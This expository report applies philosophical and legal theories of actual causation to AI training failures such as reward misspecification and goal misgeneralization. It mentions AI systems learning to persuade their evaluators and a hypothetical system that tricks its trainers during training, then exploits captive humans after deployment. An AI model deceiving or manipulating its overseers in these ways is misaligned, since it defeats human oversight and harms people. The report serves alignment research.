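# Actual-causation theories applied to failures of trained AI systems

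## What it means to say that part of a training process caused a failure

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and a particular outcome it brought about, such as this spark and this fire, rather than sparks and fires in general. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have given precise accounts of it, mostly for small cases such as accidents, shootings and broken windows. These accounts also bear on what developers should change when a language model flatters its users or a game-playing agent goes after the wrong object. The developers can rewrite the rule that scored the system's behaviour during training, gather different training situations, or leave the training alone and repair the trained model. Each choice depends on some view about what caused the failure.

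### From reward to policy

The question is easiest to state for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Developers supply a reward function, the rule that scores behaviour during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) represents it as a function that takes a state, an action and the next state, and returns a number. Developers also supply, by design or by default, a training distribution, which is the range of situations the system meets in training and how often each occurs. As the system acts and collects reward, an algorithm adjusts the parameters of a neural network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Training produces a policy, a mapping from observations to actions. After training, the policy usually stays fixed, and the system acts according to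 its parameters without the reward function running.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a convenient example, a small grid game in which an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one each time a monster runs into it. The agent can also pick up shields, which earn no points but destroy a monster when it hits the agent, using up the shield. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone. The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps and then let it play for 200. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, but after that the agent had often destroyed them all, and it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

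Reward misspecification, one of two standard names for failures of this general kind, means that the reward function scores unwanted behaviour highly. Ward, Everitt and colleagues give the example of a human rater who approves a credible-sounding summary that misses the key points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this "goal misspecification" and cites an experiment in which systems trained on people's feedback became better at persuading the people judging their answers, but gave correct answers no more often than before.

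Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system was rewarded correctly in training but competently pursues another goal in new situations. For Shah and colleagues, "competently" means that the system is still capable of the intended task, in that a little tuning would bring the ability out, but its behaviour amounts to doing some other task well. This excludes a system that merely gets stuck or acts at random. They do not require that the system represent a goal internally or have anything like a desire. The shield-gathering agent qualifies, since it never earned a point for a shield.

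### Causes in general and the cause of this failure

"This kind of reward produces flattery" and "this reward caused this failure" are different claims, and evidence for one can fall well short of establishing the other. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, contrasts the statement that smoking causes lung cancer with the statement that David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused his cancer last year. Another of Halpern's examples is a car accident caused by faulty brakes, not by the pouring rain or the driver's drunkenness. Someone who blames the brakes can still accept that rain and drunkenness cause accidents. Similarly, rewarding users' approval may tend to make language models flatter people, even if one particular model's flattery came from something else, perhaps the text it learned from before it received any rewards.

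A post-mortem needs a singular claim about what caused a particular failure. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) distinguishes singular from general claims by when people need them. General claims help engineers building a system predict how it will behave, but once an unwanted event has happened, its probability no longer matters and the question is why it happened. This distinction is slightly too sharp for AI training, because developers will train again and so still care about tendencies. What they know about tendencies is also much of their evidence about what a different training run would have produced, though it does not settle what caused the individual failure.

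Much experimental work on training data makes only the general claim. *GUDA* (2026), which presents a method for tracing the output of image-generating models to groups of training data, compares a model trained on all the data with one trained without a given group. The paper states that "counterfactual" refers to this comparison between models, not to a counterfactual about an individual case. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) objects that most methods of this type concern the "average model" expected from a dataset and overlook the particular training run that produced the model being studied.

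### A model with two equations

Working out what would have happened in an individual case requires a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation for each that fixes its value from the others. The equations have a direction. *Pearl on Actual Causation* (Hitchcock, 2021) explains that the left side depends on the right side and not the reverse. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value. The analyst then recomputes everything downstream and leaves everything upstream unchanged.

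For a trained system, two equations are enough to begin with:

policy = T(reward function, training distribution, algorithm, random seed)

failure = f(policy, deployment situation)

T stands for the whole training procedure. "Algorithm" covers the network design and optimiser settings. The random seed fixes the chance elements, such as the network's starting parameters, so in principle the same four inputs always give the same policy. Failure is 1 if the system fails and 0 otherwise. No published analysis appears to compare the reward with the learned policy in a model of this kind, so the model and verdicts below are this report's own, but they draw on facts from published experiments where these exist.

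The simplest test to run on such a model is the but-for test, which courts have long used. One event is a but-for cause of another if both happened and the outcome would have been different had the first variable taken some other value. In *Bostock v. Clayton Cty*, a 2020 employment discrimination case, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that the test is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The Court added that the standard can be sweeping because events often have several but-for causes.

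The shield-hoarding agent's failure has several but-for causes. One is the short training episodes, which lasted 25 steps. Shah and colleagues also trained an agent on 100-step episodes, in which it met situations with no monsters. It behaved almost identically to an agent trained on the full 200 steps, and once the monsters were gone, it picked up shields at roughly the rate of an agent moving at random. The long test episodes were also a but-for cause, although hardly anyone would want to call them the fault. If the training had stayed the same but play had stopped after 25 steps, the monsters would still have been there, collecting shields would still have been sensible, and the failure would not have occurred.

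Whether the reward function caused the failure is harder to say, because the answer depends on what replaces it. Suppose the developers had added a penalty for picking up a shield when no monsters are left. This penalty targets the failure directly, but in episodes of 25 steps the situation almost never comes up, so the penalty would almost never have affected an update to the network. Training would have produced nearly the same policy, and the failure would have remained. Suppose instead they had added a small penalty for picking up any shield, whether or not monsters were left. That penalty would have affected training, and the agent might have learned to prefer apples or to go without protection. Nobody has reported training either agent. Under the but-for test, a reward function is a cause if some alternative would have changed the outcome. With no limit on the alternatives, nearly any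 reward function is a but-for cause of nearly any failure, so an analyst has to specify the alternative before the verdict means much.

As the useless penalty illustrates, a reward function shapes the policy only through the scores it actually gave during training. *Pop quiz*, a forum post on how researchers classify AI failures, likewise notes that if the feedback is wrong only on inputs that never came up in training, correcting it does not change the resulting system. A commenter on the post went further and called it silly to sort failures by a hypothetical reward that had no causal influence on the model.

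This is an objection to one popular way of distinguishing reward misspecification from goal misgeneralization. The post *Outer vs inner misalignment* starts with a definition in which the developers apply the original reward function to the system's behaviour in the new environment. If competent but undesirable behaviour gets a high score, it counts as reward misspecification, and if it gets a low score, it counts as goal misgeneralization. The post acknowledges that there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward function to a very different environment. Even when there is only one, the procedure describes the failure but does not identify its cause, because the score in deployment came too late to affect the policy.

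### The policy stands between training and failure

The policy itself was a but-for cause of the failure, because the failure would not have happened if the shield-gatherer had followed the best policy, which turns to apples when the monsters are gone. But the same is true of any failure that some possible policy would have avoided, and that includes almost all failures. Developers who hear that "the model caused it" therefore learn almost nothing about what to do.

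The opposite mistake is to hold the policy fixed and vary the reward. Holding an intermediate step fixed hides any effect that passes through it. The reward function does not appear in the second equation, so with the policy held at its actual value, the failure stays at 1 under every possible reward. This can make it seem that the reward made no difference and the model went wrong by itself. The calculation would give the same result even if the developers had directly rewarded the exact behaviour they later complained about.

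Ward and colleagues reach this structure by a different route. They draw a causal link from one mechanism of a system to another when retraining after a change to the first would alter the second, with all other mechanisms held fixed. If human raters had rewarded different behaviour, training would have produced different network weights, so there is a link from the feedback to the weights. The way behaviour follows from the weights would have been the same whatever the raters did, so there is no link from the feedback to that step. However, the reward can enter the second equation directly in systems that go on learning after release, or that receive their reward as an observation while they act, as another agent in Shah and colleagues' study did.

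With an ordinary fixed policy, though, the reward and the policy are steps in the same causal chain, so asking which one caused the failure is like asking whether a house burned down because of the faulty wiring or because of the fire it started in the wall. Experts seem to get this wrong. More than ten full-time alignment researchers took the quiz in *Pop quiz*, which uses "outer misalignment" and "inner misalignment" as rough equivalents of reward misspecification and goal misgeneralization. In one scenario, an AI system learns to write changes to a codebase. Human programmers judge correctly whether each change is useful, and the system earns its reward when they accept one. After deployment, it builds farms where captive humans spend all day accepting useless changes. A majority called this outer misalignment. Another scenario adds only that the system knew during training that it was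 being trained, and wrote useful code to trick the programmers. Almost everyone called that inner misalignment. But because the longer version only adds information, anyone sure of the answer to it should at least have found the shorter one ambiguous.

One explanation, which the post offers as speculation, is that people call a failure "outer" when its description focuses on the training process and "inner" when it focuses on how the learned model works. The label would then depend on which of the two equations the description emphasizes. Most failures involve both a training process that produced a bad model and a bad model that then did something, so they can't be classified this way. The post's participants changed their minds fairly quickly once they discussed the scenarios.

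Studying the policy can still be useful. Developers can sometimes repair a model without retraining it, and they can examine the network to try to identify which part produced the behaviour. But then the candidate causes are parts of the policy, and the contrast is between one part and another.

### Why this policy and not another that scored as well

A better question for a post-mortem is why training produced this policy rather than another. According to Shah and colleagues, misgeneralization can occur when two settings of a network's parameters both do well in training but behave differently in the test situations. The setting that training produces depends on chance, including the starting parameters, and on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and algorithm to settle on some solutions more readily than others. Investigators can therefore ask whether any policy that avoided the failure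 would have scored as well in training as the one the system learned.

If no well-behaved policy scored as high in training as the policy that failed, the rewards counted against good behaviour, and the reward function is the natural place to look for the cause. For example, a rater who prefers smooth summaries gives a lower score to an accurate summary that sounds less assured. If some well-behaved policy scored just as high, the rewards did not separate it from the bad one, and the explanation has to include whatever else led training to produce the bad one.

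Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. Colour and shape had always gone together in training, so heading for yellow things had earned the same reward as heading for lines. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 test runs, a total that excludes runs where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Neither the reward nor the training mazes favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network and the algorithm, or from the seed. The seed is an unlikely source because the researchers found the behaviour consistent across several seeds.

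The algorithm and the training distribution are both plausibly but-for causes of the failure. Including some red lines in the training mazes would also have broken the tie, and Langosco and colleagues name both greater variety in the environment and a different inductive bias as possible remedies. The training distribution explains why there was a tie, while the algorithm explains why it was resolved in favour of colour.

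Training rewards rarely favour two policies exactly equally. Shah and colleagues point out that the shield-gathering agent's training contained the information it needed, since it ate some apples, got points for them, and never got points for a shield. But a policy that always preferred shields did well enough. *Outer vs inner misalignment* treats fault as a matter of degree. Rewards and inductive biases both contribute to every action a policy takes, so the paper proposes measuring how much of the training reward would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour. If correcting a few data points would have prevented it, the rewards were mainly at fault. If the inductive bias was so strong that hardly any correction would have helped, the fault lies in how the system generalized. This seems like the right sort of quantity to measure, but measuring it requires finding out what a different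 training run would have produced.

Zhang and colleagues have gone furthest towards applying the but-for question to stages of training, such as pretraining and fine-tuning. They define the effect of a stage as the model's actual performance minus the performance it would have had without that stage's updates. They estimate this difference from records of the training run and check the estimate by retraining without the stage. In one experiment, a model learning to detect toxic comments had also picked up a spurious association between toxicity and words for race, gender and religion. They divided its training into ten stages. Retraining without the three stages that had most strengthened the association weakened it, and retraining without the two that had worked against it strengthened it.

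The accuracy of the estimates varies by stage. For a classifier of face photographs, their correlation with the results of retraining was 0.84 for the last of three stages but only 0.55 for the earliest. The researchers' bound on the error grows exponentially with the number of training steps that follow the stage, so early stages are hard to judge in principle, although on chest X-rays the estimates were worst for the last stage. Each stage also has its own data, loss function and optimiser settings, and leaving the stage out removes all of them together, so a large effect does not show which of them mattered.

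A small effect does not show that a training stage was harmless. If two stages each taught the model the same bad association, and either would have been enough to cause the failure, leaving out just one of them would change almost nothing. Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised their definition of actual causation with such cases in mind.

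## Two stone throwers and one bottle: the Halpern–Pearl definition and degrees of responsibility

Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's stone arrives first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's passes through the space where the bottle stood. Most people would say that Suzy's throw broke the bottle and Billy's did not. Under the but-for test, however, neither throw was a cause. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's stone would have broken the bottle a moment later, and if Billy had not thrown, Suzy's stone would still have broken it.

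This is preemption, in which one cause produces the outcome and stops a backup cause that would otherwise have produced it. Hitchcock traces the objection that the but-for test fails in such cases to a 1925 law review article.

### Lewis's chain and the lawyers' sufficient set

In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis proposed that one event causes another if a chain of events connects them and each event in the chain is a but-for cause of the next. The last event need not depend directly on the first.

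The proposal works when the backup drops out early. Suppose Billy lets Suzy go first and would have thrown only if she had not. The flight of Suzy's stone depended on her throw, and the breakage depended on the flight. An intervention does not change anything upstream, so if the stone had vanished in mid-air, Suzy would still have thrown, Billy would still have held back, and the bottle would have survived. A chain of dependence links Suzy's throw to the breakage, so her throw was a cause.

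When both stones are in the air, Lewis's chain has no last link, because if Suzy's stone vanished at any point in its flight, Billy's would still break the bottle. Hitchcock points out that adding more intermediate steps does not help. Lewis's account also counts some things as causes that it should not. Suppose Suzy throws and Billy blocks her stone to save the bottle. Her throw caused the block, and the block kept the bottle whole, so the account makes her throw a cause of the bottle's survival.

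Lawyers have a different remedy, the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed in the 1980s. A condition passes if it belonged to a set of conditions that actually held and were together enough for the outcome, and the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. Suzy's throw passes, even though Billy was throwing too, because her throw and her perfect aim were together enough to break the bottle and her aim alone was not.

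Billy's throw also seems to pass, since a perfectly aimed throw guarantees a broken bottle. Wright answers that logical sufficiency is too weak. A series of causal laws must actually have operated between the condition and the outcome, and Billy's series stopped before his stone hit anything. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, writes this requirement in structural equations. Each event in the series must be a necessary member of a set that is sufficient for the next event. Suzy's throw was sufficient for her stone to hit, and the hit was sufficient for the bottle to break, but no such series connects Billy's throw to the broken bottle.

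The formal version has its own flaw, which Beckers (2023) demonstrates with two assassins in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*. The stone throwers can illustrate it too. Suppose Suzy never throws and Billy breaks the bottle. Suzy's stone did not hit because she did not throw it. Billy's stone hit because he threw it and Suzy's did not hit. His hit broke the bottle. Every step satisfies the test, so Suzy's failure to throw qualifies as a cause of the breakage, which Beckers calls absurd.

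### The modified Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl kept the but-for question but allowed the analyst to ask it while holding parts of the situation still. They published one version in 2001 and a revised one in 2005, and Halpern modified it again in 2015. The 2015 definition applies to a candidate cause, which may be one variable or several together, within a given model and given background facts. It has three clauses:

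- Factuality: the candidate cause and the outcome both actually happened.
- Dependence: there is some other value for the candidate, and some set of other variables, such that the outcome would not have happened if the candidate had taken that other value while the variables in the set stayed frozen at their actual values.
- Minimality: no smaller part of the candidate satisfies the first two clauses by itself.

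In symbols, for a candidate X = x and an outcome φ, the dependence clause requires a value x′ and a set of variables W, with actual values w, such that

[X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

The arrows mark interventions, and ¬φ means that φ does not happen. The frozen set is the contingency, and together with the new value x′ it forms a "witness" that the candidate was a cause. The set may be empty, and the clause then reduces to the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also a cause under this definition. Minimality excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

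The verdict on the bottle depends on having a model in which the two stones play different parts. With only the throws and the bottle as variables, the equation would be "the bottle breaks if Suzy throws or Billy throws", which treats them alike. Halpern and Pearl add a variable for each hit:

Suzy hits = Suzy throws

Billy hits = Billy throws and Suzy does not hit

bottle breaks = Suzy hits or Billy hits

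In the actual situation both children throw, Suzy hits, Billy does not, and the bottle breaks. To test whether Suzy's throw was a cause, we set it to 0 and hold "Billy hits" at its actual value of 0. Neither stone then hits, and the bottle doesn't break. The outcome depends on her throw under this contingency, so her throw was a cause.

If Billy's throw is set to 0, Suzy's stone still hits and the bottle still breaks. Holding any of the other variables at their actual values doesn't change this, so his throw was not a cause. It isn't part of a joint cause with Suzy's throw either. Cancelling both throws would save the bottle, but hers already qualifies as a cause alone, so the minimality condition rules out adding his.

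The frozen situation is strange because Suzy does not throw, yet Billy's perfectly aimed stone misses for no reason. Chockler and Halpern concede in *Responsibility and Blame* that it may be unreasonable to consider. Hitchcock makes it easier to accept by explaining that Suzy's throw affects the bottle along two routes, by sending her own stone and by stopping Billy's from hitting. Freezing the fact that Billy's stone misses closes the second route and leaves only the effect of her own stone.

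The 2001 version let the analyst give other variables values that they never had. The analyst could count Suzy's throw as a cause by supposing that Billy had not thrown, but could also count Billy's throw as a cause by supposing that Suzy had not thrown. Halpern and Pearl therefore added the condition that, with the candidate cause at its actual value, the outcome must still occur under the supposition, even when the analyst puts intermediate steps back to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this condition because the bottle does not break when Suzy's throw is removed and Billy's hit is put back to its actual value of 0.

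In 2003 Hopkins and Pearl found a case that this condition did not exclude. A loads B's gun, but B does not shoot. C loads and shoots a different gun, and a prisoner dies. The 2001 definition counted A's loading as a cause of the death, because it allowed the analyst to suppose that B had shot and C had not. The 2005 revision required the outcome to occur even when the analyst applies only some of the suppositions. If the analyst supposes only that C did not shoot, the prisoner survives even though A loaded B's gun, so the revised definition does not count A's loading as a cause.

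The 2015 version does not need these extra conditions, because it holds variables fixed only at their actual values. It also avoids a problem with elections. Suppose a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2. Under both earlier versions, the two losing votes are not causes of the victory, but they become causes if we add a third candidate who receives no votes. Under the 2015 version, they are not causes in either case. Halpern proves that this version is the strictest of the three, in that anything it counts as part of a cause is a cause under both of the others.

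### Two matches and one fire

In overdetermination, unlike preemption, two or more causes operate together and each is enough for the outcome by itself. Suppose two people each drop a lit match in a dry forest, and either match would have burned it down. (Halpern's example has lightning in place of one of the matches.) If one match is taken away, the other still burns the forest. Freezing the other match at its actual value does not change this, because that value is "dropped", so neither match alone is a cause under the 2015 definition. Taking away both matches prevents the fire, so the pair is a cause, and each match is "part of a cause". Under the earlier versions, each match is a cause by itself, because the analyst may suppose that the other was not dropped.

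If the wood had been so wet that the fire needed both matches, each match would have been a but-for cause. The 2015 definition gives one joint cause for the dry forest and two separate causes for the wet one, whereas the earlier versions give the same answer for both. Halpern counts this as an advantage, and adds that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause under the 2015 definition.

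In the bottle case, unlike the fire, an analyst can hold fixed the fact that Billy's stone hit nothing, which shows what Suzy's stone did. Two stages of training that could each have taught a model the same bad association might fit either pattern. If both stages strengthened the association, they resemble the two matches. If the earlier stage taught it so thoroughly that the later one added nothing, they resemble Suzy and Billy. This comparison is an extrapolation from the toy cases. To tell the two patterns apart, investigators need a record of what each stage did to the network, as well as the fact that both stages took place.

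Causes can also differ in size. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant in a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company is a but-for cause. If it takes 50, the two are a joint cause, like the matches. If it takes 80, A's dumping is the only cause and B's is not even part of a cause, although B dumped more than half as much. Courts usually want to hold B partly responsible, and a yes-or-no definition of causation makes that difficult.

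### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern proposed adding a degree of responsibility to the yes-or-no judgment of whether something is a cause. The degree is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other variables whose values must change before the outcome depends on the candidate cause. A but-for cause needs no such changes, so its degree is 1. Something that is not a cause has degree 0.

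Their leading example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets all eleven votes, no single vote is a but-for cause. Five other voters would have to switch sides, making the result 6–5, before any one of the remaining votes could decide it. Each voter therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the vote is 6–5 to begin with, each of the six majority voters could change the result alone and has degree 1. In a 1001–0 vote, the degree is 1/501.

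The 2015 definition needs a slightly different formula, because it never changes the other variables to make the outcome depend on the candidate. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, set the degree at 1/k, where k is the number of variables in the cause plus the number of frozen variables, using the cause and witness that make k smallest. In the 11–0 vote, the smallest joint cause that includes a given voter consists of six votes with nothing frozen, so the degree is again 1/6. Suzy's throw has degree 1/2, because her throw is the only variable in the cause and Billy's hit is the only frozen variable.

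The original formula gives Suzy a degree of responsibility of 1/2 only in the simple model without hit variables, where Billy's throw has to change. In the model with hit variables it gives her 1, because freezing a variable at its actual value does not count as a change. Chockler and Halpern recover 1/2 by ruling out the situation in which Billy throws accurately and misses. The newer formula gives 1/2 without such a rule because it also counts frozen variables.

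| Case | Original degree | Modified degree | Sum of modified degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle, with hits in the model | Suzy 1 (or 1/2 if Billy cannot miss), Billy 0 | Suzy 1/2, Billy 0 | 1/2 |
| Two matches, either enough | 1/2 each | 1/2 each | 1 |
| 11–0 vote | 1/6 each | 1/6 each | 11/6 |
| 6–5 vote | 1 for each majority voter | 1 for each majority voter | 6 |

Degrees of responsibility are not shares, since their sum over the throws, matches or votes in a case need not be 1. Six voters can each have a degree of 1, and Suzy can be the only thrower who caused the breakage and still have a degree of just 1/2. A degree of 1/2 for a reward function therefore doesn't mean that it has half the fault, or that the other half must lie in the data. The degree reflects how much backup there was, and Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to measure fault tolerance. A component with a degree of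 1 for a system's success is a single point of failure. If three redundant components have a degree of 1/3 each, the system can survive the loss of any two.

Every variable also counts equally, regardless of the size of the thing it represents. If an analyst splits one of the two matches into two smaller ones, each enough to start the fire, the other match's degree of responsibility falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although that match has not changed. Two developers could get very different degrees of responsibility for the same training run if one treats the dataset as a single variable and the other treats each document in it as a variable.

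The measure has some support from psychology. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), it matches the way people allocate responsibility, at least qualitatively. This supports using the degrees as a rough guide, but not relying on the difference between 1/5 and 1/6.

### Blame and what an agent believed

The degree of responsibility is defined for known facts. Chockler and Halpern's "degree of blame" is for an agent who had to act without knowing them. It is the expected degree of responsibility, which is the average of the act's degree of responsibility across the situations the agent considered possible before acting, weighted by the probability the agent gave each situation.

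Their clearest example is a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle has live bullets, the rest have blanks, and nobody knows which rifle is live. All ten shoot and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0. But if each marksman thinks all ten rifles are equally likely to be the live one, each has degree of blame 1/10.

Suppose that before throwing, Suzy considers four situations equally likely. In the first, Billy has already broken the bottle, so her degree of responsibility would be 0. In the second, Billy throws extra hard and the two stones hit together, so her degree is 1/2. In the third, her stone arrives first, and in the fourth, Billy does not throw. The original formula gives her a degree of 1 in both. Her degree of blame is the average of the four, (0 + 1/2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5/8. If Billy's stone cannot miss,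 her degree of responsibility in the third situation falls to 1/2, which lowers her blame to 1/2.

Blame also partly serves the legal aim of holding company B accountable in the polluted river example. B might have no causal role when it takes 80 kilograms to kill the fish, but if B did not know how much A would dump, it should have considered it possible that its own 60 kilograms would matter. Halpern notes that B then receives some degree of blame without having been a cause.

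The degree of blame depends heavily on whose beliefs go into the calculation. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor had no idea of the danger, the degree of blame is 0 relative to what the doctor believed, but high relative to what the doctor should have known from reading the literature and taking the patient's blood pressure. The formula doesn't specify which beliefs to use, and Chockler and Halpern leave that for lawyers to argue. They also say that their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent, both of which matter for moral blame.

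### Verdicts change with the variables

The most serious objection to all these definitions is that the verdict depends on which variables the analyst includes. In the bottle example, Suzy and Billy are alike in the model without hits and different in the model with them, but the added variables record something that happened and that a witness could have seen. The example of the two matches is more troubling. Suppose the analyst adds a variable, "the second match burned the forest alone", which is 1 when someone drops the second match and nobody drops the first, and writes the equation for the fire as "first match, or second match alone". The new model predicts a fire in exactly the same circumstances as the old one. But the analyst can now hold "second match alone" at its actual value of 0, remove the first match, and find that there is no fire. The first match becomes a cause by itself,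 and the second is not even part of one. Adding the mirror-image variable instead reverses these verdicts.

Halpern, who gives this example with lightning and a match, accepts the result. He treats including the variable as a way of saying that one cares whether the fire was due to the lightning. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern 2014) argues more generally to lawyers that dependence on the model is a feature of the approach. The dispute then becomes which model better represents the relevant parts of the world, which people already argue about in court.

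Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, argue that the choice of variables in a causal model is partly subjective. Once an analyst has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct, because the equations describe the results of interventions that someone could in principle carry out. An engineer might blame a traffic accident on the design of the road, an educator on the driver's training, and a psychologist on the driver's recent breakup, and all of these answers can be reasonable. Halpern and Hitchcock still want analysts to justify their choices, as a lawyer who blames the brakes must be ready to do.

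In *Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's 2016 book of the same name, Rosenberg and Glymour grant that no theory could win unanimous agreement on every case from law and everyday life. But they expect a theory to give unambiguous answers in the cases it is meant for, and not to violate people's most basic judgements about causation and responsibility. Halpern's reply seems adequate when the disputed variable stands for an event that investigators can check, such as whether a stone hit. It is weaker for a variable like "second match alone", which only redescribes facts already in the model but still reverses the verdict.

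Adding a variable can make a verdict worse even when the variable represents a real event. In the earlier case where Billy blocks Suzy's stone, a model with variables for the throw, the block and the breakage gives the correct verdict under the Halpern–Pearl definition, that Suzy's throw did not cause the bottle to survive. Hitchcock adds a variable for the stone's flight. The analyst can then remove the throw while holding the flight fixed. Billy sees no throw and does not block, but a stone that nobody threw is still in flight, and it breaks the bottle. The definition therefore counts Suzy's throw as a cause of the bottle's survival. The usual repair is to forbid such combinations, either by listing them in the model or by ranking situations by normality. Both methods require a judgement that the equations do not supply.

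Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, argue that the definitions have trouble with a class of cases. In one, a switch sends current through one of two circuits, and a light comes on whichever circuit is live. Intuitively, the position of the switch did not cause the light to come on, because it only changed the current's route. But the 2015 definition counts it as a cause, because the light goes out if we freeze the unused circuit at "off" and flip the switch. Freezing the backup gave the right answer for Suzy but gives the wrong one here.

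Their own definition allows the analyst to hold a variable fixed only if it would have stayed the same when the candidate cause changed. Both circuits change when the switch does, so the analyst can hold neither fixed. The light comes on either way, so the switch is not a cause. Billy's throw does not depend on Suzy's, so the analyst may suppose that Billy does not throw, and whether the bottle breaks then depends on Suzy's throw. The definition also requires that each step between a cause and its outcome be a cause itself, and it rules out a candidate whose alternative value would have met the same conditions.

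However, the new definition still depends on the model. A modeller can leave out the hits, take it as given that Billy is throwing, and write that the bottle breaks "if Suzy throws, or if she does not and Billy's stone gets through". This equation has the same form as the one for the light. Lee and Bareinboim conclude that any definition on which the switch is not a cause must also imply that Suzy's throw is not a cause in this model, so distinguishing preemption from switching is a matter of modelling. They also treat the case in which Billy waits for Suzy to go first as having the structure of a switch. This implies that her throw did not cause the bottle to break, even though hers was the only stone thrown. Hitchcock considers the opposite verdict the natural one.

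Describing the outcome in more detail can help identify which event caused it, as adding variables can. In Lee and Bareinboim's example, Alice and Bob both send a file to a server that keeps only the first to arrive, which is Alice's. Only Alice's request caused the outcome "the server has Alice's file", but the two requests overdetermine the outcome "the server has a file". Similarly, an investigator of a trained model may find different causes for "the model deceived a user" and "the model deceived a user with this particular false excuse".

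In Hitchcock's view, none of the definitions perfectly matches people's judgements, and actual causation may be partly subjective, like justice. The underlying equations can still be right or wrong, though, and one can use them to predict the effect of an intervention without any definition of actual causation. A developer therefore needs only the equations to work out whether a new reward function will prevent the next failure, but needs a definition to say which of several things caused a past one.

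### Beckers's counterexamples and rival definition

Beckers objects to the 2015 definition itself, and builds a counterexample from Halpern and Pearl's story of the prisoner. This time C shoots only if B does not. As before, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, C does, and the prisoner dies. If A had not loaded the gun, the prisoner would still have died, because C would still have shot. If B had shot, the prisoner would also have died, because B's gun was loaded. But if A had not loaded the gun and B had shot, C would not have shot and the prisoner would have lived. A's loading and B's not shooting together satisfy all three clauses, so A's loading is part of a cause of the death, even though nobody fired the gun A loaded. The modified formula gives A's loading a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

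The rival is Beckers's counterfactual NESS definition, which keeps the series of sufficient steps and adds a condition. The candidate must lead to the outcome along some path of such steps, and there must be another value of the candidate that would not have led to it along that path or any part of it. Suzy's throw led to the breakage through her own hit. Had she not thrown, the bottle would have broken along a longer path that includes Billy's hit, so her throw still counts as a cause. The definition also excludes the absurd cause described earlier, Suzy's failure to throw when Billy breaks the bottle, because throwing would have led to the breakage along part of the same path. Under this definition, A also did not cause the prisoner's death, because the only sufficient set that needed the loaded gun also needed B to shoot, and B did not.

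These are real improvements, but Lee and Bareinboim show that the definition counts the switch as a cause of the light, as the Halpern–Pearl definition does. The two approaches also agree more often than the arguments between them suggest. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) gives conditions under which a definition modelled on the NESS test is equivalent to the Halpern–Pearl definition of the time, and those conditions hold in all the examples that Halpern and Pearl had considered. Halpern says in the 2015 paper that there is no convincing way to argue that a definition is the right one, and the best one can do is show that it is useful. A sensible precaution in a post-mortem would be to check whether the verdict holds under more than one definition.

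### The cost of deciding what caused what

Checking a candidate cause can take a lot of computation, because the analyst may have to try every set of frozen variables. For Suzy's throw, the analyst can freeze or leave free three variables, Billy's throw and the two hits, which gives eight sets. Thirty such variables would give more than a billion. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable is a cause under the 2015 definition is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every model. Under the 2001 version, the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder still.

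Finding degrees of responsibility requires additional computation. For the 2005 version of the definition, *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) describes a procedure that finds the degree by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. It needs only a few rounds, but each round requires solving another hard problem.

Alechina and colleagues show that if no equation in a model contains a "not", a computer can decide causation under the 2015 definition in polynomial time, though finding the degree of responsibility remains NP-complete. If the equations also contain no "or", it can solve both problems in polynomial time. The fire with two matches meets the first condition, but the bottle does not, because Billy's stone hits only if Suzy's does not. Cases of preemption usually contain a "not" of this kind.

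Lee and Bareinboim timed several definitions on randomly generated models. With a ten-second limit, their programs for the 2015 definition and two of its rivals ran out of time beyond about twelve variables. Their program for their own definition typically took less than a second with twenty variables when no variable had more than three direct inputs.

These limits matter most when the variables are parts of a neural network, which can number in the millions. A post-mortem of a training process might involve only a reward function, a few datasets and a handful of training stages, and a computer could search the possible contingencies quickly if it had the equations. Finding the equations is harder. Seven training choices with two options each give 128 combinations, and the direct way to learn what any one would have produced is to train another model.

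## Two game-playing agents: how the verdict depends on the comparison chosen

Researchers can seldom afford to train the alternative models needed for a causal verdict, but they sometimes do so for small video games. The best-studied example is CoinRun, in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Three research groups have produced the same failure in this game, and two of them have removed it by changing the training levels. The failure in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, is more famous, but nobody appears to have retrained that agent on a corrected reward.

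### The agent that ran past the coin

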